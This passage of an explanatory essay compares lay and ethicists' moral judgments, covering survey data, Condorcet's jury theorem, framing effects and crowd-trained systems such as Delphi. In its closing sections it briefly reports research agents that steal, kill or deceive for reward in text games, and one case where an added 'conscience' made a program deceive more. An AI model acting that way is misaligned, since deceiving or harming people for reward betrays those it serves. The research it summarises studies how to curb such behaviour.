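The 41-point gap between ethicists and other professors is the largest in the table, but it overstates how strongly they disagreed, because their average ratings differ by only 0.7 points. Many of the ethicists who disapproved of eating meat must have done so mildly, and a professor who moves from 5 to 4 on the scale changes sides. A researcher who stored only majority labels would record that ethicists call eating meat bad and other professors do not, although both averages are within a point of neutral.

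It is also unclear how closely the ethicists' disapproval of eating meat was connected with what they ate. They were the most likely group to say they never ate meat, but about as likely as the other groups to say they had eaten it at their last evening meal. People who said they ate meat only one to three times a week also reported eating it at that meal more often than those figures would suggest, so some of them probably understated how much they ate. Some of the ethicists may have given the verdict they found easiest to defend without being fully convinced of it, though these findings don't show that they were wrong about meat.

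A later study in German-speaking countries, *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), again found that ethicists judged meat-eating more strictly, and this time they also reported acting accordingly. But ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than their colleagues on some other issues, so ethicists aren't stricter in general.

The comparison group consisted of professors, so a university education alone can't explain the difference. But the survey doesn't show how far ethicists differ from the public, most of whom are not academics.

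### Bioethicists and the American public

Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 US bioethicists and compared some of their answers with public opinion. They found bioethicists more likely than the public to accept abortion and less likely to accept paying organ donors. The researchers' post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives these shares of bioethicists who found each practice ethically permissible:

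| Practice | Bioethicists who found it permissible |
|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% |
| Selecting embryos to avoid somewhat painful medical conditions | 82% |
| Clinicians helping patients to end their own lives | 59% |
| Selecting embryos for non-medical traits, such as eye colour or height | 22% |
| Paying people for organs, such as kidneys | 15% |

Pollsters often ask the public a slightly different question from the one put to ethicists. In the 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, 28 points below the bioethicists' figure. Some of that 59% may still think abortion is wrong, which would make the gap on the moral question larger.

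On assisted dying, bioethicists and the public seem to agree. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, says that half of each group accepts it, though the figure for bioethicists is 59%. The bioethicists were asked about helping patients who request it. CMDA, an association of Christian doctors and dentists, complains in *At the Table or On the Menu* that Pierson and colleagues cite polls of the public and of physicians without giving the questions. CMDA opposes assisted dying, but its complaint is reasonable. Someone might accept help for a dying patient with strict safeguards and reject it for anyone else who asks. If only one poll mentions terminal illness, similar percentages can hide a disagreement.

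The same problem would affect a public poll on embryo selection. Bioethicists' support falls from 82% to 22% when the purpose changes from avoiding a painful condition to choosing a trait such as height. A poll that asked only whether parents may choose between embryos could not be compared with either figure.

Paying for organs is the clearest case in which bioethicists are stricter than the public, although CMDA notes that the percentages can't be compared directly because the methods differed. Bioethicists are more divided about paying blood donors, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Their objection to buying kidneys may therefore depend on features that blood donation lacks, such as major surgery and the permanent loss of an organ.

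Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists are less diverse than both the US population and academics in other disciplines. This makes it hard to tell whether a gap between bioethicists and the public comes from expertise or from who becomes a bioethicist. Gregg rejects the idea that the field should mirror public opinion, but someone who agrees with him could still worry that a narrow membership leads bioethicists to overlook some objections.

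### Choosing accident victims by age

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published rules that forbid a car to choose between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Visitors to the Moral Machine, by contrast, strongly preferred to spare the young. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. These two preferences conflict less with the rules, which put human life above animal life and under which programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

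The commission's members were not all ethicists, but bioethicists tend to agree with them. The journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, who reported on Pierson and colleagues' survey, writes that bioethicists tended to give equal consideration to saving lives regardless of age, while the public tends to put younger patients first. The disagreement about age therefore extends beyond experts on cars and visitors to one website.

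Part of the disagreement about cars may come from differences in the task. The commission was writing a rule for every car, while each visitor to the Moral Machine chose between two groups in a single accident. Chen and Xie suggest that people may judge a standing policy more strictly than a single decision. The Moral Machine also did not let visitors choose equal treatment, which the commission's rule on age requires. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that people often choose equal treatment when a survey offers it.

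A defender of the Moral Machine can reply that its visitors were free to ignore age. If they had all done so, they would have saved the young and the old about equally often, but they saved the young more often. Both results can be right, because a person may want cars to ignore age and still save the child when the only alternative is to save an older adult. A manufacturer deciding whether a car should use age at all needs to know whether people want equal treatment, and a poll cannot show this unless it offers that option.

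### What might explain the differences

Ethicists might differ from the public because they know more facts. This can't explain the gap on the footbridge dilemma, which states all the facts that matter. It may explain part of the gap on organ payments if bioethicists know more about what happens to people who sell a kidney. Ethicists may also know more than other professors about how farms treat animals. But none of these surveys tested what people knew. To find out whether the gap closes, researchers would have to give lay people the relevant facts and ask them again.

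Familiarity with philosophical arguments fits the survey results on meat better. Philosophers have written a great deal about eating animals, and 60% of ethicists disapproved of it, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. The same survey found a smaller difference on charity, another subject with a large philosophical literature, where 89% of ethicists, 85% of other philosophers and 73% of other professors said that giving away a tenth of one's income was morally good. The groups hardly differed on replying to students, which philosophers rarely write about. However, people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which only some people, chosen at random, hear the arguments. Even if the arguments changed people's minds, that wouldn't show that they were good arguments.

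Ethicists may also give more weight to those whom a poll leaves out. Animals can't take part in one, few of the visitors who described themselves on the Moral Machine's trolley pages were older people, and few members of the public are poor enough to consider selling a kidney. In all three cases the ethicists' verdict protects the group with little or no say. But few members of the public are waiting for a kidney either, and some patients may die because of a ban on payment. Concern for people outside the poll could therefore support either side of the debate over organ markets.

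Abortion doesn't fit this pattern. A fetus can't answer a poll, yet bioethicists are more permissive than the public. Abortion might still fit if an early fetus has no interests to protect, but people disagree about that too. Unfamiliar arguments aren't an obvious explanation for the gap either, because Americans have heard both sides for decades. Religion may explain more. In the 2024 survey, fewer than half of the very religious bioethicists thought abortion permissible, compared with an overwhelming majority of the less religious. If bioethicists are less religious than the public, the gap should be smaller between bioethicists and lay people who are similarly religious.

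## What agreement between the two groups would show

Suppose lay people and ethicists judged 100 moral cases in a careful study, and the majorities in the two groups gave the same verdict on 90 of them. Anyone who uses this finding as evidence about right and wrong needs an argument that such agreement makes the shared verdicts more likely to be correct.

A simple argument estimates how often lay people are right from how often they agree with ethicists. If ethicists are right about 80 of the 100 cases and lay people agree with them on 90, then lay people are right about at least 70 and at most 90. A more ambitious argument compares the two groups to witnesses. If two strangers separately report that a getaway car was red, their agreement makes the claim more believable than either report alone. In the same way, a verdict that lay people and ethicists share might be more reliable than the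 verdicts of either group.

### The premises of the argument

The witness argument needs five premises:

1. The case has a correct answer, and people's opinions about the case don't determine what it is.
2. Ethicists are right more often than they are wrong.
3. Lay people are right more often than they are wrong.
4. The two groups do not tend to make the same mistakes.
5. The two groups agree about the case.

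Counting how often the two groups agree can establish only the fifth premise. The yardstick argument doesn't depend on the third or fourth premise, but it works only if ethicists are right much more than half the time.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. If no moral verdict is ever correct, agreement between the two groups can't show that one is. If a society's attitudes make acts right or wrong, a good poll of that society nearly settles whether an act is right, and ethicists' agreement adds little.

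### Condorcet's jury theorem

The second, third and fourth premises are about accuracy and independence. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes that shows how much both matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he considered questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and almost certain to be right in a very large group.

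If five voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 68% of the time, which is better than any single voter. The majority is right whenever at least three voters are. There are ten ways to choose three voters out of five, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 35%. The chance that exactly four are right is about 26%, and the chance that all five are right is about 8%. The unrounded figures add up to about 68%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, which is worse than any single voter.

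| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | If each is right 51% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 52% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 54% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 74% | Under 0.1% |

A large crowd therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members have. This is a serious problem in ethics because nobody can look up the answers to check whether people are right 60% or 40% of the time.

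People's inconsistency limits how accurate their moral judgments can be. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then to judge them again about a week later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. If the dilemmas have correct answers, at least one of the two answers is wrong whenever someone switches sides, so at least 7% of the answers across both rounds were wrong. Majority voting works well despite this kind of error, provided that different people waver at different times and in different directions.

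### Why a crowd's errors are not independent

If 1,000 independent voters each had a 60% chance of being right on every question, nearly all polls would split between 57 to 43 and 63 to 37. Real polls on moral questions range from near unanimity to an even split. So something about each case must push many people the same way, either towards the truth or away from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes. They include shared evidence, language and concepts, and a secret ballot does not remove them. In the portrait case, all 1,000 respondents read the same two sentences. If the sister has already entered a competition and the sentences leave this out, every respondent lacks the same important fact.

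A defender of the theorem can try to restore independence by considering only cases with the same common causes. But some of these groups will consist of misleading cases, which most people get wrong, so the assumption about accuracy fails instead. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Suppose that each person has a 70% chance of being right on 80 out of 100 questions, but only a 30% chance on the other 20, which are misleading. One person is right 62% of the time on average, a majority of five 70% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 80% of the time. The large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, and adding a million voters wouldn't change that. The encyclopedia accordingly rejects the idea that huge crowds are infallible, but describes it as plausible that larger groups tend to be more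 reliable than smaller ones.

### Two groups that make the same mistakes

Suppose the majority of lay people and the majority of ethicists are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of cases, and their shared verdict is right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always err together, they agree on every case, but their shared verdict is right only 80% of the time, the same as either group's verdict alone.

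The table also covers two possibilities in between. In every row, each group is right about 80 of the 100 cases.

| Cases out of 100 on which the groups agree | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| 90 | 75 | 15 | 83% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

If each group's accuracy stays the same, a shared verdict is weaker evidence the more often the groups agree. But a reader who learns that they agreed on 90 of 100 cases could instead conclude that both groups are more accurate than 80%. Two independent groups would agree on about 90 cases if each were right 95% of the time. They would agree just as often if each were wrong 95% of the time, and the agreement rate can't show which explanation is correct.

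Ethicists and lay people probably share some errors. Ethicists grow up in the same societies as everyone else and form moral opinions long before they study ethics. Those who use reflective equilibrium start from judgements about cases, and lay people might make the same judgements. In experiments, both groups also usually read the same short description, so they lack the same facts.

The two groups probably don't make exactly the same errors, however. Ethicists disapprove of eating meat much more often than other professors do, so they don't simply repeat what their colleagues think. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if they never dissented. Researchers can't measure moral errors directly, but they can check whether irrelevant details sway both philosophers and other people.

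### Order effects in philosophers

An order effect occurs when people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem. Others concerned moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. Still others concerned the difference between doing harm and allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order affected judgments by a similar amount in all three groups.

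The order of the examples also seems to have influenced which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, which is worrying for anyone who derives verdicts from principles. For example, 62% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other. The doctrine says that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, someone diverts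 a runaway boxcar. In the other, someone either pushes a person into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor.

People gave diverting the boxcar an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint of 4 means "neither good nor bad", so the order moved the average from the good side of neutral to the bad side. People were also more likely to give pushing and diverting the same moral rating when pushing came first (45%) than when diverting came first (24%). These figures combine philosophers and other academics, whose order effects did not differ significantly.

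Among specialists in ethics, the share who gave both acts the same rating rose from 26% to 56% when diverting came second, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these shifts was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to think that ethicists are more easily swayed by the order than other philosophers, and no sign in these data that they are less easily swayed.

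The effect on principles did not recur in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when they saw the diversion first and 62% when they saw it second. So the evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it changes principles.

### A change of wording that moves both majorities

A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In the same study, participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless the authorities adopted one of two programmes. The safe programme would certainly save 200 people. The risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Another version described the same programmes by how many people would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure with different numbers, and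 the table combines the two scenarios.

| How the scenario described the outcomes | Philosophers who chose the risky programme | Other academics who chose the risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| By how many people would be saved | 32% | 43% |
| By how many people would die | 79% | 83% |

In each version, most philosophers chose the same programme as most other academics. But both majorities preferred the safe programme in the first version and the risky one in the second, although only the wording had changed. If one programme is morally better than the other, both majorities must have been wrong in one of the versions.

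One objection to this conclusion is that both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps either choice is acceptable. Another is that participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", in which case the descriptions are not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this reading explains the effect. Experts know that the figures are meant to be exact, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman would expect them to show a smaller effect, but philosophers who claimed expertise did not.

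Thinking for longer didn't help either. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but order and framing affected their answers just as much. Fifteen seconds is far less than the months an ethicist may spend on an article, so the study isn't evidence that philosophers' published conclusions depend on wording. And because the comparison group consisted of highly educated academics, philosophers might still be less biased than the general public.

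### Judging oneself and judging somebody else

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. They surveyed students at Rutgers University and professional philosophers at a conference. In one case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. The visitor was either "you" or a man called Jim. Forty students and 62 philosophers said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

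In a second experiment, 49 philosophers said whether "you" or a man called John could permissibly divert the trolley onto the side track. The students' figures for this case come from an earlier study by other researchers.

| Question | Who acts | Philosophers who said yes | Students who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor obligated to shoot one captive? | You | 36% | 19% |
| | Jim | 9% | 53% |
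| Is it permissible to divert the trolley? | You | 89% | 65% |
| | John | 64% | 90% |

Philosophers were more willing to approve of their own actions, and students were more willing to approve of another person's. Someone who used only the "you" versions would conclude that philosophers favour sacrificing one person more than students do, and would conclude the opposite from only the versions about another person.

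If the biases did run in opposite directions, agreement between the two groups would be stronger evidence that a verdict is right, because the same bias couldn't explain both answers. But the samples were small. Horvath and Wiegmann later tested for this bias as part of a large online experiment with moral philosophers and lay people, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They conclude that it probably doesn't exist in either group, and mention another failed attempt to reproduce it.

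### The evidence that ethicists have a small advantage

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects. They randomly assigned participants to wordings expected to raise or lower agreement with a moral claim. In one scenario, a man called Carl can draw a shark away from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five being saved in one wording and the fisherman being killed in the other.

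Across the five scenarios, wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. When each scenario was considered separately, wording had a significant effect on the moral philosophers only in the one similar to the disease scenario. Lay people were also affected by the wording of the shark case.

Horvath and Wiegmann think the shark case shows a real advantage for philosophers, but the evidence is weak. An effect that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, and Wiegmann has acknowledged that the lay result would not be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios. He still expects it to replicate. Even if it does, the researchers point out that only experiments can show which biases ethicists escape, so each bias needs its own test.

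### Whether ethicists are moral experts

These experiments are part of a debate about the expertise defence. When psychologists showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers' intuitions are more reliable. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that this reply often rests on an analogy. Doubts about ordinary people's grasp of physics or mathematics don't undermine what physicists and mathematicians believe, so doubts about ordinary moral judgement shouldn't undermine what philosophers believe.

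Tobia and colleagues point out that the defence depends on two factual claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that they are better. The second is hard to show because there is no accepted way to check moral claims, and most methods philosophers favour rely on moral intuitions. An ethicist who misjudges a trolley case is therefore not corrected in the way a chess player can be by losing a game. Horvath and Wiegmann also note that they found none of the stark differences between experts and lay people that one would expect in chess or mathematics.

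A better version of the defence is that ethicists' expertise lies in argument. A good ethicist may have ordinary first reactions but be better at noticing that two of them conflict, or that a principle has an unacceptable consequence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier findings that philosophers do unusually well on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that graduate students in philosophy evaluate arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers and other comparison groups. None of the experiments on order and framing rules out this kind of expertise.

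If ethicists' strength lies in argument, there is little reason to compare their survey answers with lay people's. A questionnaire mostly collects quick verdicts, in which ethicists have shown no large advantage. A better comparison would use conclusions that ethicists reached after long study and criticism.

Shared biases also make it harder to defend deferring to ethicists when the public disagrees with them. Someone who discounts the public's judgment because wording influences it has to discount ethicists' quick judgments for the same reason. An ethicist who gives an argument is in a stronger position, because other people can examine the premises without relying on the ethicist's judgment.

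### Majorities that approve of injustice

The most direct argument against relying on majority opinion is that it has sometimes been wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticise Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics* for treating the average view as the correct one. They note that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe and is the majority view in some areas. They regard such discrimination as unethical however many people approve of it. They also cite the institutional justification of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States, which was widely accepted at the time.

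The slavery example also counts against the witness argument. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief that hardly anyone in one age could escape may seem absurd to a later age. When a belief is that widespread, ethicists are likely to hold it too. Aristotle, for instance, defended slavery in a society that practised it. A comparison of lay people and ethicists in such a society could have found excellent agreement between them, even though both groups were badly wrong about slavery.

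A defender of polling could reply that a poll of free citizens leaves out the enslaved, whose answers might have changed the result. That reply works for a society where a large share of the people were enslaved. It doesn't work for the Roma, who are a small minority in every European country and would be outvoted even if they were polled.

Talat and colleagues also object more generally, using an example much like the Delphi researchers' jar of marbles. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported on a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because a moral question, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can verify. In their view, a society forms its ethics through continuing debate and dissent.

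If this objection means that moral questions have no correct answers, it is hard to reconcile with their own examples. A majority can be wrong about the Roma only if there is a correct answer. The objection is stronger if it concerns verification. Galton could check the crowd's average on a scale, but crowds' views on discrimination have no record of verified accuracy that would justify trusting them.

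### Describing opinions without endorsing them

The researchers who built Delphi answer this criticism by saying that they describe people's moral judgements without endorsing them. Their 2021 paper contrasts this aim with attempts to model moral truth, and they warned on their website against using Delphi's outputs as advice. On this account, a prejudiced answer from Delphi can be accurate without being an endorsement, like a pollster's report that many people hold a prejudice.

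Talat and colleagues reply that a system that judges new situations is normative, whatever its makers intend. They note that the Delphi researchers also said Delphi could reason about equity and inclusion, which seems to go beyond predicting how people would answer a poll.

The defence works for a dataset whose users know what it contains, but less well for a system that answers a question with "it's wrong", because the answer doesn't show whose opinion it is. An answer such as "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this wrong" would fit the researchers' description much better.

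Accepting the descriptive defence also means giving up any claim that majority labels are evidence of what is right. If agreement with ethicists is meant to restore that claim, the premises about accuracy and independent errors matter again.

### Giving popular judgements some weight

Majority opinion can be evidence about what is ethical without being decisive. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, examine how researchers move from survey data to conclusions about what people should do. On one approach, a judgement that the people concerned make consistently gets some initial weight, and those who reject it have to explain why. The paper's example is a child who needs donated tissue from a parent. In one experiment, people held the parent responsible mainly because nobody else could provide suitable tissue, and biological kinship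 mattered less. On this approach, an ethicist who bases the responsibility on kinship has to explain why they reject the common judgement, but may still be right.

Another approach is to test whether a judgement has a suspicious source. In one study, people watched the same video of a child having a finger pricked, but some heard that the child was called Samuel and others Samantha. Those who heard "Samuel" thought the child was in more pain. This is a reason to distrust any judgement that boys and girls with similar injuries should get different pain treatment.

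Such tests can also support a judgement by ruling out a possible source of error. Lay people tend to say that a doctor "killed" a patient who wanted to live and "let die" a patient who wanted to die, whether the doctor acted or withheld treatment. Doctors and medical students gave very similar answers, so medical ignorance can't explain the pattern. All three groups could still share some other mistake.

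When experts and lay people disagree, Earp and colleagues suggest testing both sets of judgements for distortions and adjusting whichever there is more reason to revise. In some experiments, for example, lay people thought that a person who had been deceived could still give meaningful consent, which the law often denies. Courts could respond by instructing jurors more carefully, or lawmakers could reconsider the legal concept. Earp and colleagues warn that simply deferring to experts can entrench the prejudices of a small group, but they also reject the idea that the most popular answer is always the best justified.

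The same tests apply when the two groups agree. A verdict deserves more confidence if people still reach it when the order and wording change, and still accept it after hearing the best arguments against it, than if two groups gave it once in response to the same sentence.

### Being right and having a say

The defence of majority opinion considered so far is epistemic: the majority is probably right. People also defend it on the democratic ground that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. Neither defence depends on the other.

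Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why the two are easy to confuse. If Alice thinks a cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a matter of fact. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and they need a fair compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't have to. Someone deciding for them could treat their opinions as evidence, look for a compromise, or apply a moral theory and largely ignore what they think.

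On the epistemic defence, Emma and Fred are like Alice and Bob, while on the democratic defence they are more like Carla and Dan. Agreement with ethicists matters to the epistemic defence because a popular verdict is less likely to be right if ethicists reject it and there is reason to trust them. It matters much less to the democratic defence, because citizens keep the right to vote even when they disagree with ethicists.

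A poll can serve both purposes. The jury theorem is central to epistemic arguments for democracy, which hold that giving many people a vote tends to produce better decisions. Robinson is cautious about extending this to ethics, because if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a popular vote may produce only a "folk morality", as inaccurate as the physics most people would vote for.

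The democratic defence also has practical support. The creators of the Moral Machine argue that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should choose between victims, their work would be useless if the public rejected the answer and refused to use the cars. Robinson replies that compromises can't guarantee acceptance, and that methods aimed at the truth may be just as acceptable if they give everyone's opinion equal weight.

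Online crowd judgements fit the democratic defence badly. Voters know what they are deciding, can argue about it beforehand, and can change their minds at the next election. Crowdworkers label sentences for a fee, often without knowing what somebody will build with the labels, and most of the people the system affects are never asked. Talat and colleagues describe deriving moral standards from such data as "populism without democracy". Even a proper vote wouldn't justify everything a majority might do to a minority, which is why many democracies protect some rights from majority decisions.

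Lay people seem to care about how a society settles moral disputes. In an online survey of about 1,000 Americans, which was not nationally representative, respondents rated seven ways of arriving at good social policy. On average, they were favourable to decisions by an elected body, policies that most people consent to, and debates between well-intentioned experts who disagree. They were closer to neutral about policy set by a team of world-class experts. Democracy was the most popular choice.

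The survey also described a future society of highly intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. Respondents tended to accept decisions that society reached through an elected body or an expert debate, even if a decision went against their own view of abortion. This is mild evidence that people can accept a procedure while disagreeing with its result. But survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and most of these respondents expected good procedures to move society towards their own views. They were also rating procedures for making policy, so their approval doesn't show that they would accept moral labels that researchers collected from strangers online.

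## When majority opinion is enough for a narrow task

The argument for using majority opinion in a narrow task, one with a limited range of cases and a fixed set of possible decisions, is that the majority only has to be right about those cases. For example, a program that moderates social media can only hide a post or leave it up. It works well if it hides hateful posts and leaves the others alone, even if it would be useless on questions about abortion or lies about a sister's portrait.

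If the argument works, a crowd's mistakes about meat or organ sales don't matter for a program that never has to judge those topics. But anyone who relies on the argument needs evidence of how well the crowd judges the cases the program will handle, because good judgement about broken promises is weak evidence of good judgement about insults.

### Detecting hate speech

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi's training on everyday moral judgements would help it detect hate speech. They gave it only 100 training examples from two existing collections, Dynahate and Latent Hatred. It beat the best competing model by 4.05% on Dynahate and 5.81% on Latent Hatred, using a score that drops when a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones.

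The comparison models were UNICORN, the commonsense model that the researchers turned into Delphi, and T5, the language model on which UNICORN is based. Delphi differs from UNICORN mainly in its training on crowd judgements, so the gain is a reasonable estimate of what those judgements add. However, some of the judgements came from workers who had checked online posts for offensiveness, and the gain may come mostly from these rather than from opinions about everyday acts such as mowing the lawn at night.

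The labels in the two collections, not the crowd judgements, determined what counted as hate speech. When the researchers trained Delphi on one collection and tested it on the other, its lead was 8.51% in one direction and 1.31% in the other. A team with a third kind of post could not have predicted from these figures how much Delphi would help. The competitors are now old, so the test doesn't show that Delphi would improve on a current language model.

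The filter's two kinds of error harm different people. If it misses a hateful post, the people the post targets have to read it. If it flags a harmless post, the writer loses a chance to speak, perhaps only until a moderator restores the post. A platform can greatly reduce the harm from wrongly flagging posts by sending flagged posts to a moderator before hiding them.

Errors do even less harm in another of the researchers' experiments, where Delphi helped to write short stories, because a bad choice only makes a story slightly less kind. A language model proposed several sentences, and Delphi picked the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for qualities such as care and fairness than stories from the strongest competing methods, and the language was no worse.

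### Steering players in text games

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description of a scene and chooses an action. A program that learns to play for points may steal or kill if the game rewards doing so. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test from 25 such games and labelled the morally relevant events in every possible state of each game. They added an "artificial conscience", a model with commonsense moral knowledge that assesses the program's actions and steers it away from bad ones. The programs behaved better without doing worse at the games. Jiang and colleagues mention that other researchers have used Delphi in a similar way, relying on crowd judgements to decide which actions the player should avoid.

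Results were more mixed in a larger test, MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of wrongdoing. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), a program with an artificial conscience did better overall than the same kind of program without one, and better on ten of the 13 kinds, including killing and stealing. It did worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. A developer who checked only the overall score would not know that the conscience had made the program deceive more.

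That does no harm in a game, since nobody is deceived and the player can start again. The developer would need to examine deception separately before putting a similar conscience into a program that negotiates with customers.

### Learning from what most people do

Researchers can also copy people's behaviour instead of surveying them. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. Their method, ethics shaping, is for programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program may learn to rob the pharmacy if its reward depends only on fetching a medicine quickly.

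Ethics shaping uses records of what people do in each situation and adjusts the reward in two cases:

- If people almost never take an action and the program takes it more often than they do, the program loses reward.
- If people nearly always take an action and the program takes it less often than they do, the program gains reward.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much the program's choices differ from people's. Wu and Lin measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *P*(*a*) × ln(*P*(*a*)/*H*(*a*)) over all actions *a*, where *P*(*a*) is the probability that the program takes the action and *H*(*a*) is the probability that people do. Suppose a baby blocks a robot's path, and the robot drives over the baby 60% of the time, while people would do so 5% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95), or about 1.14. If the robot learns to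 drive over the baby only 10% of the time, the divergence falls to 0.02 and the penalty almost disappears.

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on three simulated tasks. In one, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the room, and five of them are crying. The robot earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses a point for each step, so the original reward has no penalty for hurting a baby. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and ethics shaping helped the robot find ones where it hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It comforted more babies than the people in the data did because it could plan its whole route to reach them.

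The researchers simulated those people too, generating the "human" data from random walks that followed ethical rules, such as going around quiet babies 95% of the time. The experiments therefore show that a program can learn rules from behaviour that mostly follows them, but they don't test the assumption that real people mostly behave ethically.

The second task, a driving simulation, shows how much the rules matter. The driver sometimes has to hit either a car or an injured cat, and Wu and Lin's simulated people put the cats first. The trained program hit far fewer cats, with no significant increase in collisions, but many real drivers would reject that priority. In the third task, the program picked up more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though its driving score was slightly lower.

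Copying behaviour also has a problem that copying verdicts doesn't, because people often do things they think are wrong. A program that learned from drivers on a road where most of them speed would learn to speed. Some admirable acts are also rare, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and a program could lose reward for doing something comparable. Wu and Lin limit their claims to basic norms that hold whatever a person's goal is, such as helping the injured, where the assumption is most plausible.

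### Allocating kidneys

There are far too few kidneys for transplant. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a surgeon who had to choose a recipient at 3 a.m., half asleep, with only a few minutes to decide and no time to read the patients' charts. He presumably also liked some of his patients more than others. The paper proposes an AI system that would predict what he would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

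The crowd's first job is to say which facts about patients should matter. The researchers plan to ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators what should and should not influence the choice, tidy up the answers, add considerations that ethicists have proposed, and check the revised list with new participants. Their early surveys gave these results:

| Most participants said it should count | Most said it should not count | Participants disagreed |
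|---|---|---|
| Urgency, time on the waiting list, chance of success | Race, gender, sexual orientation | Mental health |
| Age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant | Religion, political beliefs | Criminal record |
| Smoking, drug and alcohol abuse | Wealth, reliance on government assistance | Number of dependants |

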